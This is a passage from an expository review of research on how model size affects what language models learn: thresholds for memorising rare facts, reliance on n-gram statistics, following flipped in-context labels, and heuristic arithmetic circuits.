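The last run shows that a model of this size can store most of the facts. When it was trained on the same biographies, with the same number of exposures but 16 times as much web text, it stored almost none. The model could therefore represent the facts but could not learn them from the mixture with more web text.

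### Why a threshold appears

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing training to packing a knapsack. If the bag has limited space and the items can be divided, a packer gets the most value by starting with whatever is worth most per unit of space. In training, the space is the model's capacity, and the value is the reduction in average loss.

Suppose a model has one bit of capacity left. Using it for general web patterns would lower the average loss by one ten-billionth of a bit per token, while using it for a random fact would save one bit each time the fact comes up. The model should store the fact if it comes up once per billion tokens, because that lowers the average loss ten times as much as the web patterns would, but not if it comes up once per 100 billion tokens, when the reduction is only a tenth as large as theirs.

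Let *r* be the share of biographies in the mixture and *p* the frequency of each fact within them.

1. One bit of capacity spent on a fact lowers the average loss by *rp*. This stays the same until the model has stored the whole fact.

2. The loss on web text follows a power law in the capacity *M* spent on it: *L* = *C* + *A*/*M*ᵃ. The slope of this curve gives the value of one more bit, which is *aA*/*M*^(*a*+1) per web token. Web text makes up 1 − *r* of the mixture, so the average loss falls by (1 − *r*)*aA*/*M*^(*a*+1).

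3. Facts earn a place only when *rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)*aA*/*M*^(*a*+1).

4. When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1. The threshold for *rp*, the fact's frequency in the whole mixture, is then

threshold frequency ∝ 1/*M*^(*a*+1)

Without web text in the training data, a model can use all its capacity for facts, and the number it stores grows in proportion to its size, as Allen-Zhu and Li found. With web text, a small model gains more from each extra bit of web patterns than from any of the facts. As the model grows, learning more web patterns helps less, until storing a fact helps more. This gives a precise meaning to Wei's remark that large models are "more generous" with rare facts: they gain less from using the space for something else.

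It also explains why the change is so sudden. All the biographies are equally common, so they all become worth storing at the same model size. As the model gets larger, all the added capacity goes to biographies until it has stored every one. For 320,000 people that takes about 17 million bits, or roughly 9 million parameters, a small part of the range from 14 million to 410 million. Facts in real text vary in frequency, so they become worth storing at different model sizes, and the total loss can still fall smoothly.

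Gu and colleagues fitted the loss of their own models on web text and found *a* ≈ 0.283. The predicted exponent is therefore 1.283, so a model ten times larger should learn facts about 19 times rarer (10^1.283).

The size term of the corrected Chinchilla formula has a slightly higher exponent, but it can give a rough idea of where the threshold lies. Assuming 2 bits per parameter, the thresholds are:

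| Parameters | Fact must come up once per | Occurrences in 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 11 billion tokens | 1,300 |
| 8 billion | 180 billion tokens | 80 |
| 70 billion | 3.4 trillion tokens | 4 |

The last row is probably unrealistic. Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 exposures to reach even half of their capacity, so four exposures would rarely be enough to store a fact, even in a model with room for it. For large models, the number of repetitions may be a tighter limit than storage.

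### Testing the formula

To measure the exponent, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies. They trained models of several sizes on web text mixed with the biographies, which made up 1 per cent of the mixture. They took each model's threshold to be the frequency of the most common group on which its accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, so a model ten times larger learns facts that are about 14 times rarer, compared with the predicted 19. The measured exponent is above 1, as the theory requires, and fairly close to the prediction.

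The test on real facts used PopQA, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Each model's threshold was the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Within each of the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold generally fell along a straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic scales. The slopes differed between families, so the test supports a power law but not the particular exponent.

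A threshold that changes with model size would also explain why larger models seem to gain most on facts that smaller ones had nearly learned.

Gu and colleagues later pooled 30 models, including versions trained to follow instructions, and found that a single line fitted most of them. They used that line and the facts GPT-4 knew to estimate its size at 514 billion parameters, with a 95 per cent interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. The popularity of the facts a model knows is therefore a very rough guide to its size.

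### Rules have thresholds too

The same thing can happen with a calculation. Gu and colleagues took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points. They then mixed this modified collection with general web text. Accuracy on new slope problems stayed low and then jumped as they increased either the model's size or the share of mathematics in the mixture.

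The models had not simply memorised the answers. The coordinates ran from 0 to 99, which allows 99 million different problems. A typical run with 40 per cent mathematics covered less than 5 per cent of them, but the model solved 60 per cent of randomly chosen problems. In a second task, a 70-million-parameter model learned to find the largest of 30 numbers with 60 per cent accuracy after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples out of 10⁶⁰ possible lists.

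These results matter for Wei's second guess, because a small model that fails to learn a rule from web text may have seen it too rarely. But both tasks are simple and the examples showed every step, so the results are weak evidence about rules that a model has to work out from ordinary text.

The knapsack argument needs a small change to cover rules. A random fact saves as many bits each time it comes up as it takes to store, so its value per bit of storage depends only on how often it comes up. A rule may take many more bits to store than it saves in a single use. If a rule takes 10,000 bits to store and saves 5 bits per use, it has to come up 2,000 times as often as a fact to be equally valuable per bit. But a rule applies to every problem of its type, so it can come up more often than a fact about one person.

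### Making facts common enough to learn

If a model fails to learn facts because they appear too rarely in its training text, making them appear more often should help a model of the same size learn them. Gu and colleagues tried two ways of doing this without giving biographies a larger share of the training text.

The simpler way was to discard some of the biographies so that each remaining one appeared more often. They trained a 410-million-parameter model on data that was 20 per cent biographies, and kept different fractions of the original 1.28 million people.

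| People kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,280,000 (all) | 0.4 per cent |
| 800,000 | 1.2 per cent |
| 720,000 | 39.8 per cent |
| 640,000 | 37.5 per cent |
| 320,000 | 23.5 per cent |

The scores appear to count everyone in the original set, even the people the team had removed, so the model trained on a quarter of that set learned nearly every fact it was shown. The model learned far more facts from a smaller dataset. Adding 80,000 people to the set of 720,000 eliminated almost all of the gain, because it pushed every fact below the threshold at once.

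The other method was to add compact versions of the facts. The team continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model on the opening paragraphs of 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, along with paraphrases. They added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation, and made room by repeating the full paragraphs less often. When the entries totalled 10 per cent of the length of the original biographies, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many birth dates. At 30 per cent, each fact appeared about three times as often and the model learned 20 times as many. Keeping only half of the biographies, without compact entries, also quadrupled the number of birth dates learned.

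### How realistic is an optimal learner?

The knapsack argument assumes that a trained model is an optimal learner, one that reaches the lowest loss possible for its capacity. Real training changes the parameters in small steps and may never find the best use of that capacity. The argument also assumes that the facts and the web text share no information.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, each junk biography was far rarer than a useful one, so an optimal learner would have skipped the junk and stored just as many useful facts as it would have without the junk. After 100 exposures, the real models stored only one-twentieth as many.

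The jumps do not fit the formula very well either. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn when biographies of 320,000 people made up about 30 per cent of its data. The 410-million-parameter model needed between 30 and 40 per cent, but with four times as many people. After adjusting for the share of web text, its threshold for any one person was roughly three times lower, whereas the predicted exponent implies almost ten times lower. The larger model was trained on each biography only about 100 times, compared with about 300 for the smaller one, so shorter training may explain some of the discrepancy.

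If biographies compete with web patterns for space, learning them should also make a model slightly worse at predicting web text. Gu and colleagues' subsampling runs show no such effect. The loss on web text was 2.687 nats for the model that learned from biographies of 720,000 people and 2.688 for the model that learned almost nothing from biographies of 800,000. But the corrected Chinchilla formula suggests that the loss would rise by less than 0.01 nats, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

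Another explanation is that training undoes what a model has learned about a fact before the fact comes up again. More web text means a longer gap between exposures, so this would also produce a threshold. Huang and colleagues study this kind of interference directly. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026), an independent researcher, found a similar threshold for the ability to continue a repeated sequence of tokens. The ability appeared in all ten runs where repeated sequences made up enough of the training text, and in none of the twelve runs below that level. Dong's explanation is that below the threshold, training breaks down half-formed circuits faster than it builds them.

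Allen-Zhu and Li's marker token is evidence that learning speed matters at least sometimes. The marker didn't make the useful facts more frequent or the model larger, so an optimal learner would have gained almost nothing from it. But the real models stored about ten times as much with the marker as without it.

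## Do small models stop at simple word statistics?

Wei's second guess starts with the claim that small models might learn only first-order correlations. Researchers who have the training text can calculate simple word statistics by counting, then check how closely a model's predictions match them.

### Predicting by counting

An *n*-gram is a run of *n* words or tokens. A unigram predictor ignores the context and gives each word a probability equal to its share of the text. A bigram predictor uses only the word before:

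P(next word | previous word) = count of the pair / count of the previous word

A trigram predictor uses the previous two words, and an *n*-gram predictor uses the previous *n* − 1.

The phrase "The keys to the old cabinet" could continue with "is" or "are". If "cabinet" appears 1,000 times in the training text, followed by "is" 60 times and "are" twice, a bigram predictor gives "is" a probability of 0.06 and "are" 0.002, making the wrong verb 30 times as likely as the right one. The verb has to agree with "keys", five words back. A 6-gram predictor could use that word, but only if the exact phrase "keys to the old cabinet" appears in the training text. A rule that finds the subject and matches the verb to it works for phrases that nobody has written before.

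Long word sequences rarely repeat, so as sequences get longer there are soon too few examples to count. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the realistic limit at *n* = 4 or 5. A common remedy, called backoff, uses the longest stretch of recent context that occurs in the training text.

Taken literally, Wei's claim means that a small model should behave much like a bigram predictor.

### Simple statistics come first

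Neural networks do pass through a stage of relying on simple statistics. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found that image classifiers first use statistics such as averages and covariances, and use more complicated ones only later in training.

*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea on Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. All of them were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, and the developers released copies saved at many points during training. The researchers counted the Pile's unigrams and bigrams, generated nonsense text with the same frequencies but no other structure, and measured each saved model's loss on it. A model that has learned only bigram statistics should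 predict bigram nonsense about as well as anything can, while one that has learned to use grammar and meaning should do worse, because the text has neither.

The loss on both kinds of nonsense fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, first for unigram text, and then rose until about step 1,000. Training lasted 143,000 steps, so even the 14-million-parameter model had moved beyond bigrams within the first 1 per cent of training. This is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Wei's claim.

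Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, found a similar progression with more flexible rules. Each rule looks at up to seven previous tokens and keeps, drops or generalises each one. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule might allow any word in place of "tired" and count which words come next. Nguyen compared all 378 such rules with a 160-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. As training went on, the model's predictions moved away from rules that used four tokens or fewer and kept getting closer to rules that used six or seven.

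At the end of training, the model's top choice matched that of the best rule 78 per cent of the time. Nguyen picked the best of the 378 rules separately for each prediction, after seeing the model's probabilities, so this match is weak evidence that the model does little more than look up short sequences. A single fixed rule, backoff over up to seven tokens, matched the model's top choice only 57 per cent of the time. Much of the skill in prediction is working out which parts of the context matter, as with "keys" and "cabinet", and the rules don't cover this. Nguyen presents them as a description of the model's predictions, not an explanation.

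In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) randomly assigned otherwise identical facts in an invented language to shallower or deeper statistical evidence. Deeper evidence delayed early learning more than fourfold.

All of this evidence describes how models change during training. It supports a claim about size only if small models stay near the early stages while large ones move past them.

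### The same text, different sizes

Nguyen also trained models of three sizes on the same 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The table shows how often each model's top choice matched that of the best-fitting rule.

| Parameters | Loss (nats) | Rules using at most one token of context | Rules using up to seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.63 | 25.9 per cent | 63.8 per cent |
| 420 million | 2.43 | 24.7 per cent | 64.3 per cent |
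| 1.4 billion | 2.26 | 24.3 per cent | 65.0 per cent |

The differences are in the direction Wei guessed, but they are tiny compared with the improvement in loss. Even the smallest model matched a unigram or bigram rule only about a quarter of the time. The comparison probably understates the effect of size, because the largest model was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, which may have been too few.

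The Pythia models are a better test because every size was trained on nearly 300 billion tokens. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) took about 78,000 words from sentences that none of the tested models had trained on. They compared the log-probability each model gave to a word with those from *n*-gram predictors, for *n* from 1 to 5.

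By the end of training, small models correlated with the 5-gram predictor as strongly, or nearly as strongly, as large ones did. Every model's correlation with shorter *n*-grams fell as training continued, but it fell further in larger models. Small models had therefore learned the longer patterns without moving as far from the simple ones.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, measured this for bigrams by correlating each model's penalty on every token with a bigram predictor's penalty on the same token. The correlation was 0.74 for the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 0.69 at 160 million, 0.65 at 410 million and 0.63 at 1 billion. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in the model's penalties that bigrams account for, which falls from 54 per cent to 40. In GPT-2, an older family of models from OpenAI, the correlation fell from 0.62 in the small version to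 0.58 in the medium one and stayed level in the large one.

A similar decline appears when models are compared with people. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) uses 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed with one word by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top five predictions of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model included "swarm" and "bee", but also "new", which often follows "a" but has nothing to do with bees. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five included "colony" and no generic word like "new".

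Across all the sentences, the rank correlation between a model's predictions and 5-gram scores from Wikipedia fell from 0.57 at 70 million parameters to 0.44 at 2.8 billion. This shift generally brought larger models closer to people's answers, which correlated only weakly with the 5-gram scores, at 0.18. Jacobs and Grobol also found that removing duplicate documents from the training text weakened the link with 5-grams, especially in small models. Repeated passages may therefore partly explain why small models follow word sequences so closely.

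None of these correlations shows how a model arrives at a prediction, since even a perfect predictor would give common words and common pairs high probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues built a formula from three measures: a word's overall frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. After the first few steps of training, the formula always explained at least half of the variation in a model's log-probabilities, even at 12 billion parameters. Much of that fit may be due to language itself. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) argues that short contexts dominate natural text, and if so, short-range statistics will predict well whatever the size of the model. How the fit changes with model size is therefore more informative than how high it is, and it declined most in the largest models.

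### Comparing models at equal loss

If small and large models learn different kinds of things, they should behave differently even when their overall loss is the same. Researchers can test this by stopping a large model's training early, when its loss equals that of a smaller model trained for longer, and comparing the two.

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, did this with six of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They matched models by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A perplexity of 8 means a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

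Models with the same perplexity made similar predictions regardless of size. The team sorted tokens by whether a model's predictions for them were improving, getting worse or no longer changing. Tokens for which the 1.3-billion-parameter model's predictions had stopped changing after the first tenth of training, mostly prepositions, articles and punctuation, had also stopped changing in the larger models. But smaller models were still improving on many tokens for which the 175-billion-parameter model's predictions had stopped changing. The team also gave the models 74 sets of multiple-choice questions, with two worked examples in each prompt. Average accuracy again followed perplexity closely, and the curves for different sizes largely overlapped.

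This suggests that models of different sizes learn much the same things in much the same order, and that larger ones get further. If so, the evidence about early training is also relevant to size, because a finished small model resembles a large model partway through training. That point is later than the bigram stage, which every Pythia model had left within its first 1,000 steps.

Undertraining is unlikely to be the main reason the smallest models perform worse. The 125-million-parameter OPT model was trained on about 2,400 tokens per parameter, and the 70-million-parameter Pythia model on more than 4,000, far above the Chinchilla ratio of about 20.

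The equal-loss result comes from only one family of models with similar training procedures, and averaging over 74 tasks can hide differences on individual tasks. The labels for improving, worsening and settled predictions covered only about 60 per cent of tokens. Models with equal loss could also have learned different mixtures of rare facts and longer-range rules.

### Large models keep the simple statistics

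Large models go beyond first-order correlations, as Wei says, but they still retain them. Chang and Bergen searched trained models for bigram subnetworks, small sets of parameters that reproduce bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. They excluded the embedding parameters, which represent the tokens themselves, from the search. They found a bigram subnetwork in every model they tested, up to 1 billion parameters. The quality of the match levelled off once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters, whatever the size of the model. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the parameters gave predictions that correlated with bigram predictions at 0.96.

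Finding such a subnetwork doesn't prove that the model uses it, since the search could also find weaker ones in untrained networks. Removing the subnetworks from trained models severely damaged their predictions, which is stronger evidence that the models use them. Bigram prediction seems to be a component of roughly fixed size, which takes up a large part of a small model and a tiny part of a large one.

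Late in training, large models did better than small ones even on Belrose and colleagues' nonsense text. After step 1,000 the loss on this text began to fall again, as models learned to pick up a text's pattern from its earlier tokens, but in smaller models the loss later rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models partly forget simple statistics as more sophisticated ones displace them, while large models have room for both. If so, small models have trouble retaining simple statistics, which is almost the opposite of the problem Wei described.

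Large models also make mistakes that could come from simple correlations. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied words that appear in the same document, even if they are not adjacent. They asked models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters to complete statements such as "The capital of Canada is", covering 41 types of fact. They also tested a method that uses no language model and simply picks the candidate that appears most often in the same Pile documents as the subject. When the candidates were limited to answers of the right type, such as cities for a birthplace, this method got about 60 per cent right, the same share as the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J.

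Some of GPT-J's errors fit the same pattern. It said Tim Mitchell was born in London instead of Detroit, and 246 documents in the Pile mention Mitchell and London, while only 19 mention Mitchell and Detroit. It also said Google owned Bell Labs, when the answer was Nokia. In 38 per cent of its errors, GPT-J chose a word that appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did.

For the facts whose answers appeared least often with the subject, the figure was 95 per cent. Such a high figure is close to inevitable, because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than an answer that hardly ever does. The frequency of the wrong answers is better evidence. For these facts, the right answer appeared in about 1 per cent of the subject's documents on average, while GPT-J's answer appeared in 26 per cent. So the model was not guessing at random, although famous places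 such as London appear with many subjects and would be likely guesses anyway.

Kang and Choi conclude that scale does not remove the bias. Larger models recalled more facts, but accuracy still rose with co-occurrence at every size. The same was true of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although their training data is undisclosed, so Kang and Choi used counts from the Pile instead. This is weaker evidence than the analysis of errors, because well-documented facts are easier to learn and accuracy would rise with co-occurrence even if models used no shortcuts. Kang and Choi broke down the errors only for GPT-J, so their study doesn't show whether the share of errors that favour a word that often co-occurs with the subject shrinks as models grow.

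Other evidence is mixed. Michaelov and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models still wrongly predicted common word sequences or words related to the context, in some cases more often than smaller models did. By contrast, *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tested recall with prompts that referred to the subject indirectly instead of naming it. Recall generally got worse across five languages, but it declined less in larger models. We would expect this if larger models depended less on a direct association between a name and an answer.

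### Where small models do stop

Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models predict better than large ones, to show what a small model has failed to learn. Such text was hard to find. Larger models were better even at predicting strings of random tokens and false answers to multiple-choice questions.

So the team used two models to generate the text. At each step they subtracted the probabilities given by a 30-billion-parameter model from those given by a 125-million-parameter one, discarded any negative results and chose the next token from what remained. The resulting text is plausible according to the small model but not the large one. One passage begins with a day that wasn't all that great, then describes a woman who wakes her husband "to find that I was still asleep". The sentences are grammatical and neighbouring phrases go together, but the passage as a whole doesn't make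 sense.

Perplexity on these passages rose with model size across all six models, and the GPT-Neo models showed the same trend. During training, the 1.3-billion-parameter model first improved at predicting such text and then got worse, while the 125-million-parameter model kept improving until the end. The smallest model therefore seems not to have progressed beyond fluent, locally sensible language. A bigram predictor could not produce such passages, because it chooses each word using only the word before it.

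Small models with at least 125 million parameters therefore learn more than "first-order correlations". A more accurate version of Wei's claim is that small models rely more than large ones on nearby words and common sequences, and less on whether a passage makes sense as a whole. The measured differences between sizes are moderate.

Simple correlations are not always easy to learn, though Wei's phrase also implies that they are. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, far more than a small model could store one by one. Nguyen trained a model that could use only one token of context, and so could learn only bigram statistics, but its predictions still matched those statistics poorly after rare tokens. Similarly, *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, learned *n*-gram tables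 with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting did. The link between a rare surname and the word that usually follows it is a first-order correlation, but it is also a piece of tail knowledge, so a small model may not have learned it even if it can match verbs to subjects five words back.

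## What larger models do with flipped labels and arithmetic

The other half of Wei's second guess is that large models learn complex heuristics. Wei cited the flipped-label experiment as evidence. Arithmetic offers a different kind of evidence, because researchers have looked inside trained models to see which rules produce the answers.

### Swapping the labels

A language model can often pick up a task from a few solved examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples might only help the model recognise a task it already knows from training, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, or the model might learn from them which label goes with which kind of input. When the labels are correct, both lead to the same answer.

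Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, separated the two by flipping the labels. A very short prompt of this kind, with invented reviews, might contain:

| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish | negative |
| Dull, and an hour too long | positive |
| Clumsy jokes and a feeble plot | positive |
| Warm, funny and beautifully acted | (the model fills this in) |

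The last review is favourable, so a model that relies on the labels' usual meaning will answer "positive", while one that follows the examples will answer "negative".

The team used six classification tasks, including identifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Each prompt had 16 examples of each class, and each model labelled 100 new items per task. The team scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so accuracy falls when a model follows flipped examples. A model that scores 90 per cent with correct examples would score 10 per cent if it reversed every answer, while guessing would give 50 per cent.

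| Models | Parameters | Lowest accuracy with every example flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 350 million to 175 billion | about 50 per cent |
| PaLM | 8, 62 and 540 billion | 31 per cent |
| PaLM after instruction tuning | 8, 62 and 540 billion | about 50 per cent |
| text-davinci-002 | undisclosed | 22.5 per cent |

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3 per cent when the examples were labelled correctly. It gave the reversed answer 77.5 per cent of the time when the labels were flipped, while small models hardly changed their answers.

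Associations learned from ordinary text would not lead a model to call a favourable review negative. To do that, it has to combine the sentiment of the new review with the labels that the prompt gave to similar reviews. This fits Wei's description of a complex heuristic, and since it requires no rare facts, better memorisation is an unlikely explanation. However, the experiment doesn't show which rule a model uses. It might swap the two labels or copy the label of the most similar example.

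The evidence about size is strongest for Google's PaLM models, which had the same training data and procedure, whereas the other comparisons mix size with differences in training. The conclusion that only large models can reverse their answers is also partly circular. Jerry Wei and colleagues classed every GPT-3 model as "small" because none of them reversed their answers, yet the largest GPT-3 model has nearly three times as many parameters as the middle PaLM model.

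### Labels without a meaning

The team also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no usual meaning to override. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. In deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters did about as well as guessing, while the 540-billion-parameter model did much better. On easier tasks, such as classifying sentiment, even small models could beat guessing.

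In one test, each example was a list of 16 numbers instead of text, and its label depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of those numbers was above a threshold. The largest of OpenAI's Codex models beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, which tested three families of models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 datasets. They first gave the examples random labels, so the prompt could only show what kind of task it was. Accuracy was about the same at every size, and even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. They also tried replacing the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so a model could learn what the labels meant only from the examples. Accuracy then rose steeply with size, although less on harder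 tasks. Larger models were therefore no better at recognising a familiar task, but much better at learning a new pairing of inputs and labels.

### Is there a size threshold?

Later work makes the divide between small and large models look less sharp. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They used as many examples as the prompt could hold and recorded the models' probabilities as well as their answers. They conclude that their results support neither the claim that small models ignore flipped labels nor the claim that large models can fully override what they learned in training.

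Their models learned the flipped labels well enough to beat guessing, but then stopped improving. Even with the longest prompts, their predictions remained less certain than with normal labels. Larger models did not consistently narrow this gap. From the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model to the 70-billion-parameter one, the gap in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, shrank from 0.52 to 0.17 on film reviews but grew from 0.75 to 1.00 on news topics.

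Kossen and colleagues also asked models to identify which of two researchers on the team had written a private message, a new task that no model could have learned in training. All the LLaMA-2 models beat guessing, and the larger ones did better. So the smaller models could learn something new from examples, but less well.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested newer open models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters and argues that they cannot flip their labels. The paper's main measure, an "override rate", is exactly zero, but it could not be anything else because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The accuracy figures are more informative. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 92.5 per cent on film reviews when given eight correct examples and 47.4 per cent, about the level of guessing, when given eight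 flipped ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had fallen no further than that level, even with more examples. The number of examples matters too. On sentiment tasks, a single flipped example lowered the Llama model's accuracy by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 billion and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks that involve understanding a passage. These models do not use the standard transformer design, so comparing them with PaLM does not isolate the effect of size.

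Training also affects whether a model follows flipped labels. After instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, even the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model did no better than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training that makes models treat labels as arbitrary symbols. Although this training included no flipped labels, symbol-tuned models of every size followed them much better than instruction-tuned models. A failure to follow flipped labels therefore doesn't show that a model is too small to represent the rule.

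### Why larger models follow the examples more

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) compares the inner workings of models of several sizes. It measures how strongly each model prefers one label to the other, then splits that preference into a part, *P*, that follows the usual meaning of the words and a part, *R*, that follows the examples in the prompt.

If the two parts add up, the preference for the usual label is *P* + *R* with correct examples and *P* − *R* with flipped ones. Suppose a small model has *P* = 2 and *R* = 1. With flipped examples its preference is 1, so it still gives the usual label. If a larger model has *P* = 3 and *R* = 5, its preference is −2, so it gives the flipped label.

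These numbers are invented, but the study found that both parts grew with model size and that *R* grew faster. It also found the same kinds of components at every size, though in larger models more of them carried information from the examples. This suggests that small models have a weaker version of the same mechanism, and that a sudden reversal in the answers can come from gradual growth in both parts.

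Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) offer a mathematical explanation in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, based on a much simpler network. Each example in the network's prompt is a list of numbers, and its label is a weighted sum of them plus random noise. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. A network of size *r* can use only *r* directions, and they prove that the best such network keeps those in which the inputs vary most. In a film review, the major directions might correspond to words such as "positive" and "negative", and the minor ones to words such as "even" and "just".

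When the prompts used in training are long, the network's average squared error on a new prompt is approximately

error ≈ *U* + [(*r* + 1)*S* + *rU* + *rσ*²]/*M*

where *M* is the number of examples in the prompt and *σ*² is the amount of noise in their labels. *S* is the strength of the signal in the directions the network uses, and *U* is the strength of the signal it misses. A larger network misses less, which lowers *U*, but it also picks up noise from more directions, which raises *rσ*².

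Take a prompt with 16 examples and a signal of total strength 1, half of it in the two main directions and the rest in six minor ones. The formula gives these errors:

| Network | No noise (*σ*² = 0) | Noisy labels (*σ*² = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Small (*r* = 2) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Large (*r* = 8) | 0.56 | 1.06 |

The large network does better with clean labels and worse with noisy ones. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were more accurate when the examples were correct, but lost more accuracy as the team flipped more of the labels. When the team added an irrelevant sentence to each review, the 13-billion-parameter model focused mainly on the review, while the 70-billion-parameter model attended to both.

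The theory explains sensitivity to scattered errors better than it explains a complete reversal. Flipping every label changes the sign of every weight, but *S* and *U* depend only on the squares of the weights, so the predicted error stays the same for a network of any size. The simple network has no prior associations with the labels that it would need to override.

Ordinary text rarely swaps the meanings of "positive" and "negative", so the ability to follow flipped labels can have little effect on loss. A more general ability to rely on the passage over a familiar association would matter more, for example when a contract gives a common word a special meaning. Flipped-label tests suggest that larger models are better at this, but they don't measure how much this ability contributes to larger models' lower loss on ordinary text.

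### How a model subtracts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how four models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =", using numbers from 0 to 300 and all four basic operations. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity on a different sum, such as 21 + 17, and inserted it into one component at a time. If this changed the answer, the component was involved in the calculation.

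In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the calculation has three main stages:

1. Neurons in the first layer register simple properties of each number, such as whether it is greater than 100 or ends in 8.
2. A few attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals sign, where the model predicts the answer.
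3. In the second half of the network, individual neurons respond to particular numerical patterns. Many of them raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern.

One of these neurons responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. It can do so without the exact answer, because it detects any pair whose first number exceeds the second by roughly that much. Other neurons respond to a number's last digit, to its remainder after division, or to two equal numbers.

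A simplified version of 226 − 68 shows how such rules can work together. The first rule in the table comes from the study. The other two are invented examples of types the researchers found. Each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
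| The result is between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Only 158 fits all three rules, though each rule alone allows other answers. A real model combines many more neurons, which add different amounts. Nikankin and colleagues call this method a "bag of heuristics". The model doesn't work through the columns and borrow, as a schoolchild would, or look up a stored answer to the whole problem.

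The team classified 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as rules of recognisable types. They then switched off one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums to which that type applied, and by less on other sums. This is good evidence that the rules help to produce the answers and that several rules support each answer. When the model got a sum wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but they raised the score of the right answer slightly less than when it got a sum right.

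### Do larger models have better rules?

The mechanism matches Wei's term well, since a complex heuristic need not be an exact algorithm. But the study found it in all four models, the smallest of which has 6 billion parameters. It therefore doesn't show that models acquire such rules only when they become large. Their accuracy varied widely:

| Model | Parameters | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
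|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |

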